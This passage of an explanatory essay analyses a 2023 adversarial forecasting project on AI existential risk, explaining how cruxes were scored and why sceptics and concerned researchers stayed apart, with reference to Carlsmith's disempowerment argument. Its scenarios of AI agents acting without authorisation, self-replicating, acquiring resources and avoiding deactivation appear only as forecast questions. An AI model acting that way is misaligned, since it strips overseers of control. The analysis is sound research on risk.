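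An incident in which AI agents act without authorisation can be serious and still fall far below the trillion-dollar threshold of the high-impact failures step. An attack that does $10 million of damage reaches one hundred-thousandth of that threshold. It doesn't satisfy the premise, so it matters only as evidence about larger failures, and people can reasonably disagree about what it shows. It might show that developers can't control their systems, or it might be the kind of warning that Carlsmith allowed for, and lead developers to add safeguards that make a much larger failure less likely.

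Raising the superforecasters' probability for disempowerment from 5% to 40% would take evidence about 13 times as likely if the step is true as if it is false. Carlsmith would presumably see the same evidence, and if he updated by the same amount, his probability would rise from 40% to 89%. The overall estimates would then differ by a factor of 7, instead of the factor of 3 that would remain if he stayed at 40%.

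### An attempt to find the decisive evidence

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that looked for evidence that could bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Open Philanthropy funded it.

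The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, some recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so we can't use the size of the gap to judge how divided experts are in general.

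They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's disempowerment, since it excludes a future in which AI systems held all the power and people lived comfortably.

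Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. On a log scale, the sceptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points accounts for 45% of that narrowing.

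Arguments may have caused little of the narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason, at a time when governments and the public were reacting to GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise most of the other's main arguments.

### How the researchers scored a crux

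The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. All but one had a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

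They scored a crux for one person by its value of information, which is how much that person expects the answer to improve their forecast. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a forecaster expects to score by using probability b when a is right:

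D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the probability of the crux at 35%. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if the crux happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether the crux will happen is worth about 2% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. Some of the concerned group's best questions have similar scores.

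The researchers used logarithms partly because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

For a pair of people, they calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much the pair's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer. They measured disagreement by adding the divergences in both directions. This sum has a simpler form:

D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

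The score multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log-odds, so it gives small probabilities more weight than a difference in percentage points would, but less than a ratio would.

### How much the best crux would help

The strongest crux is whether METR or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this was the best crux for 49, counting its short and long versions together. No other question was best for more than seven.

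Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Their two probabilities for the finding combine to 22.2% under the geometric mean of odds. The researchers used this number to average over the two possible answers, and found that settling the crux would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. They also write that the gap would fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points, but the numbers in the table give about 21.7. The 5.35% is the reduction in divergence, and the researchers seem to have calculated 21.48 by applying that percentage to the gap in points.

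| Measure of disagreement | Before | Average after the answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 22.7 | 21.7 | 4.6% |
| Divergence in both directions | 0.49 | 0.47 | 5.35% |
| Ratio, averaged on the log scale | 115 | 107 | 1.5% of the log gap |

On every measure, the best crux leaves nearly all of the disagreement between these two people in place.

The small improvement comes only from the case where METR doesn't find these abilities, not from Yael and Blake converging on a middle estimate. If METR did find them, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. By contrast, the same finding would raise the sceptics' median from 0.1% to 1% and leave the concerned group's median at 25%. The ratio between the medians would fall from 250 to 25, though the gap in points would hardly change. But the median sceptic gave this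 finding only a 1% chance.

People could also disagree about which events would count. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a model could "avoid being deactivated" just by keeping copies of itself with several cloud providers, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which the commenter thought was far harder. A person who expects AI to be safe may imagine the mildest event that satisfies the question, and a person who doesn't may imagine a much worse one. They could then predict different updates even if they would react to any particular event in the same way.

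### Why an answer can widen a gap

Consistent forecasters can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. Yael's two conditional estimates average 22.9%, her present estimate, when weighted by the 31.5% probability she gives the finding. They average 21.9% when weighted by the pair's combined probability of 22.2%. The expected convergence in percentage points therefore comes almost entirely from Blake's belief that the finding is less likely than Yael thinks.

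The same rule explains the worst crux for convergence, which was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The median pair was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would drop to 15% if it happened, but would rise to almost 34% if it didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. Their combined probability is about 5%, so the method puts most of the weight on the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried. Under Riley's own 20%, the possible changes in Riley's estimate would average to zero.

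This method can be used to calculate the expected gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters after each of his steps is settled. If a step fails, both totals become zero, so the expected gap is the gap with that step certain, multiplied by the step's combined probability. The current gap is 4.9 points. Learning whether disempowerment would follow from high-impact failures would reduce the expected gap to 1.4 points, while learning about high-impact failures would reduce it to 3.1 and learning about catastrophe would reduce it to 3.8. Settling timelines, incentives or alignment difficulty would increase it to 5.6, 5.3 or 6.1 points respectively.

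So disempowerment is both the largest source of the disagreement and the most useful step to settle. In other comparisons these could be different steps, because how much a step adds to the disagreement depends only on the ratio of the two sides' probabilities for it, while the usefulness of settling it also depends on how likely each side thinks it is to fail.

### Why the groups had different cruxes

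The concerned group and the sceptics wanted to know different things. The table gives the median value of information for some of their best questions, as a percentage of what a person would gain by learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

| Question, for 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least three of five alignment researchers halved their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
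| Have two major powers been formally at war for a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Is there a theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Has METR found that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster give AI extinction at least 5%? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Do top superforecasters expect technology by 2100 that could cause extinction? | 0% | 0.45% |

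Each group would learn most from seeing people who reason like its members change their minds. If those people did so by 2030, they would probably have seen evidence that would convince the group too, so its members probably weren't promising to copy them.

The other differences follow from what each group doubted. Many sceptics thought that killing every human would be very hard and that AI systems would not seek power by default, so they cared about lethal technology and real demonstrations of power-seeking. The concerned group already expected a powerful misaligned system to be extremely dangerous, and wanted to know whether anyone could align powerful AI. A solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%, but would leave the sceptics' median at 0.1%.

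The groups also disagreed about which chain of probabilities to multiply, and two people who start from different chains may have no shared step to settle. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the sceptics' approach "default-success" because they multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Teshi's side used "default-failure", multiplying the probabilities of everything that had to go right for humanity to survive. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left this point out when they listed the other side's best arguments.

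Economic evidence had an even less predictable effect. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave it 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would prove that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would prove that people could control AI well enough to make money from it. The median member of either group would not change their risk estimate if US growth averaged at least 4% a year up to 2030. So even clear evidence for Carlsmith's incentives premise could leave people disagreeing about whether it made catastrophe more or less likely.

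### What the groups did agree on

The project's forecasts also roughly indicate which part of the argument divides people. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

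Sceptics expected such a long delay partly because AI might still need people for a small but important set of tasks, and because physical abilities might lag behind cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop this powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the two groups agreed on when a capability will arrive.

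Their estimates also came closer together for less extreme outcomes and longer periods:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| The same bad outcomes within about 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

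If we treat existential catastrophe as a special case of the bad outcomes in the third row, about 30% of the log gap comes from disagreement about whether any of those outcomes happens by 2100, and the other 70% from disagreement about whether it becomes an existential catastrophe. This split is approximate because the medians may come from different people. It resembles the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, who nearly agreed about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure but disagreed about what would follow.

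### How far to trust predicted updates

All the evidence available by 2030 could reduce the disagreement by more than the 5% from the best single crux. The researchers never asked how people would update if several surprising events happened together. We can't add the effects of separate cruxes, because the events are probably correlated. A longer list of cruxes might also have included a better one.

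A very low estimate limits how much change a person can expect. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher. One sceptic ran into a version of this problem after starting at 0.000001% and guessing that there was about a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. That suggested the forecast was already too low, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. A later revision, made with what the sceptic called "very little in the way of logic", brought it to 0.0001%. The total change was less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but it removed 27% of the log gap between this person and someone at 25%. No crux in the study removed nearly as large a share of the gap for the median pair.

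People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

Their answers about warning shots were also unstable. One question imagined an AI disaster that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one that killed at least 100,000 or did $10 billion of damage. The $10 billion figure is a hundredth of Carlsmith's threshold. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put existential catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. When concerned participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' median in the longer exercise was 1.3%. If the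 answers from the longer exercise are right, two disasters would reduce the ratio between the groups' estimates from 250 to 13, partly by making the concerned group less worried.

Settling a step changes a person's total by the calculated factor only if that total is the product of the steps. One sceptic in the project had directly estimated 0.2%, then got about a hundredth of that by working through Carlsmith's questions. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and lowered their direct estimate to 0.1%. That is still about 50 times the product, so most of the estimate doesn't come from the steps, and settling one of them might hardly change it.
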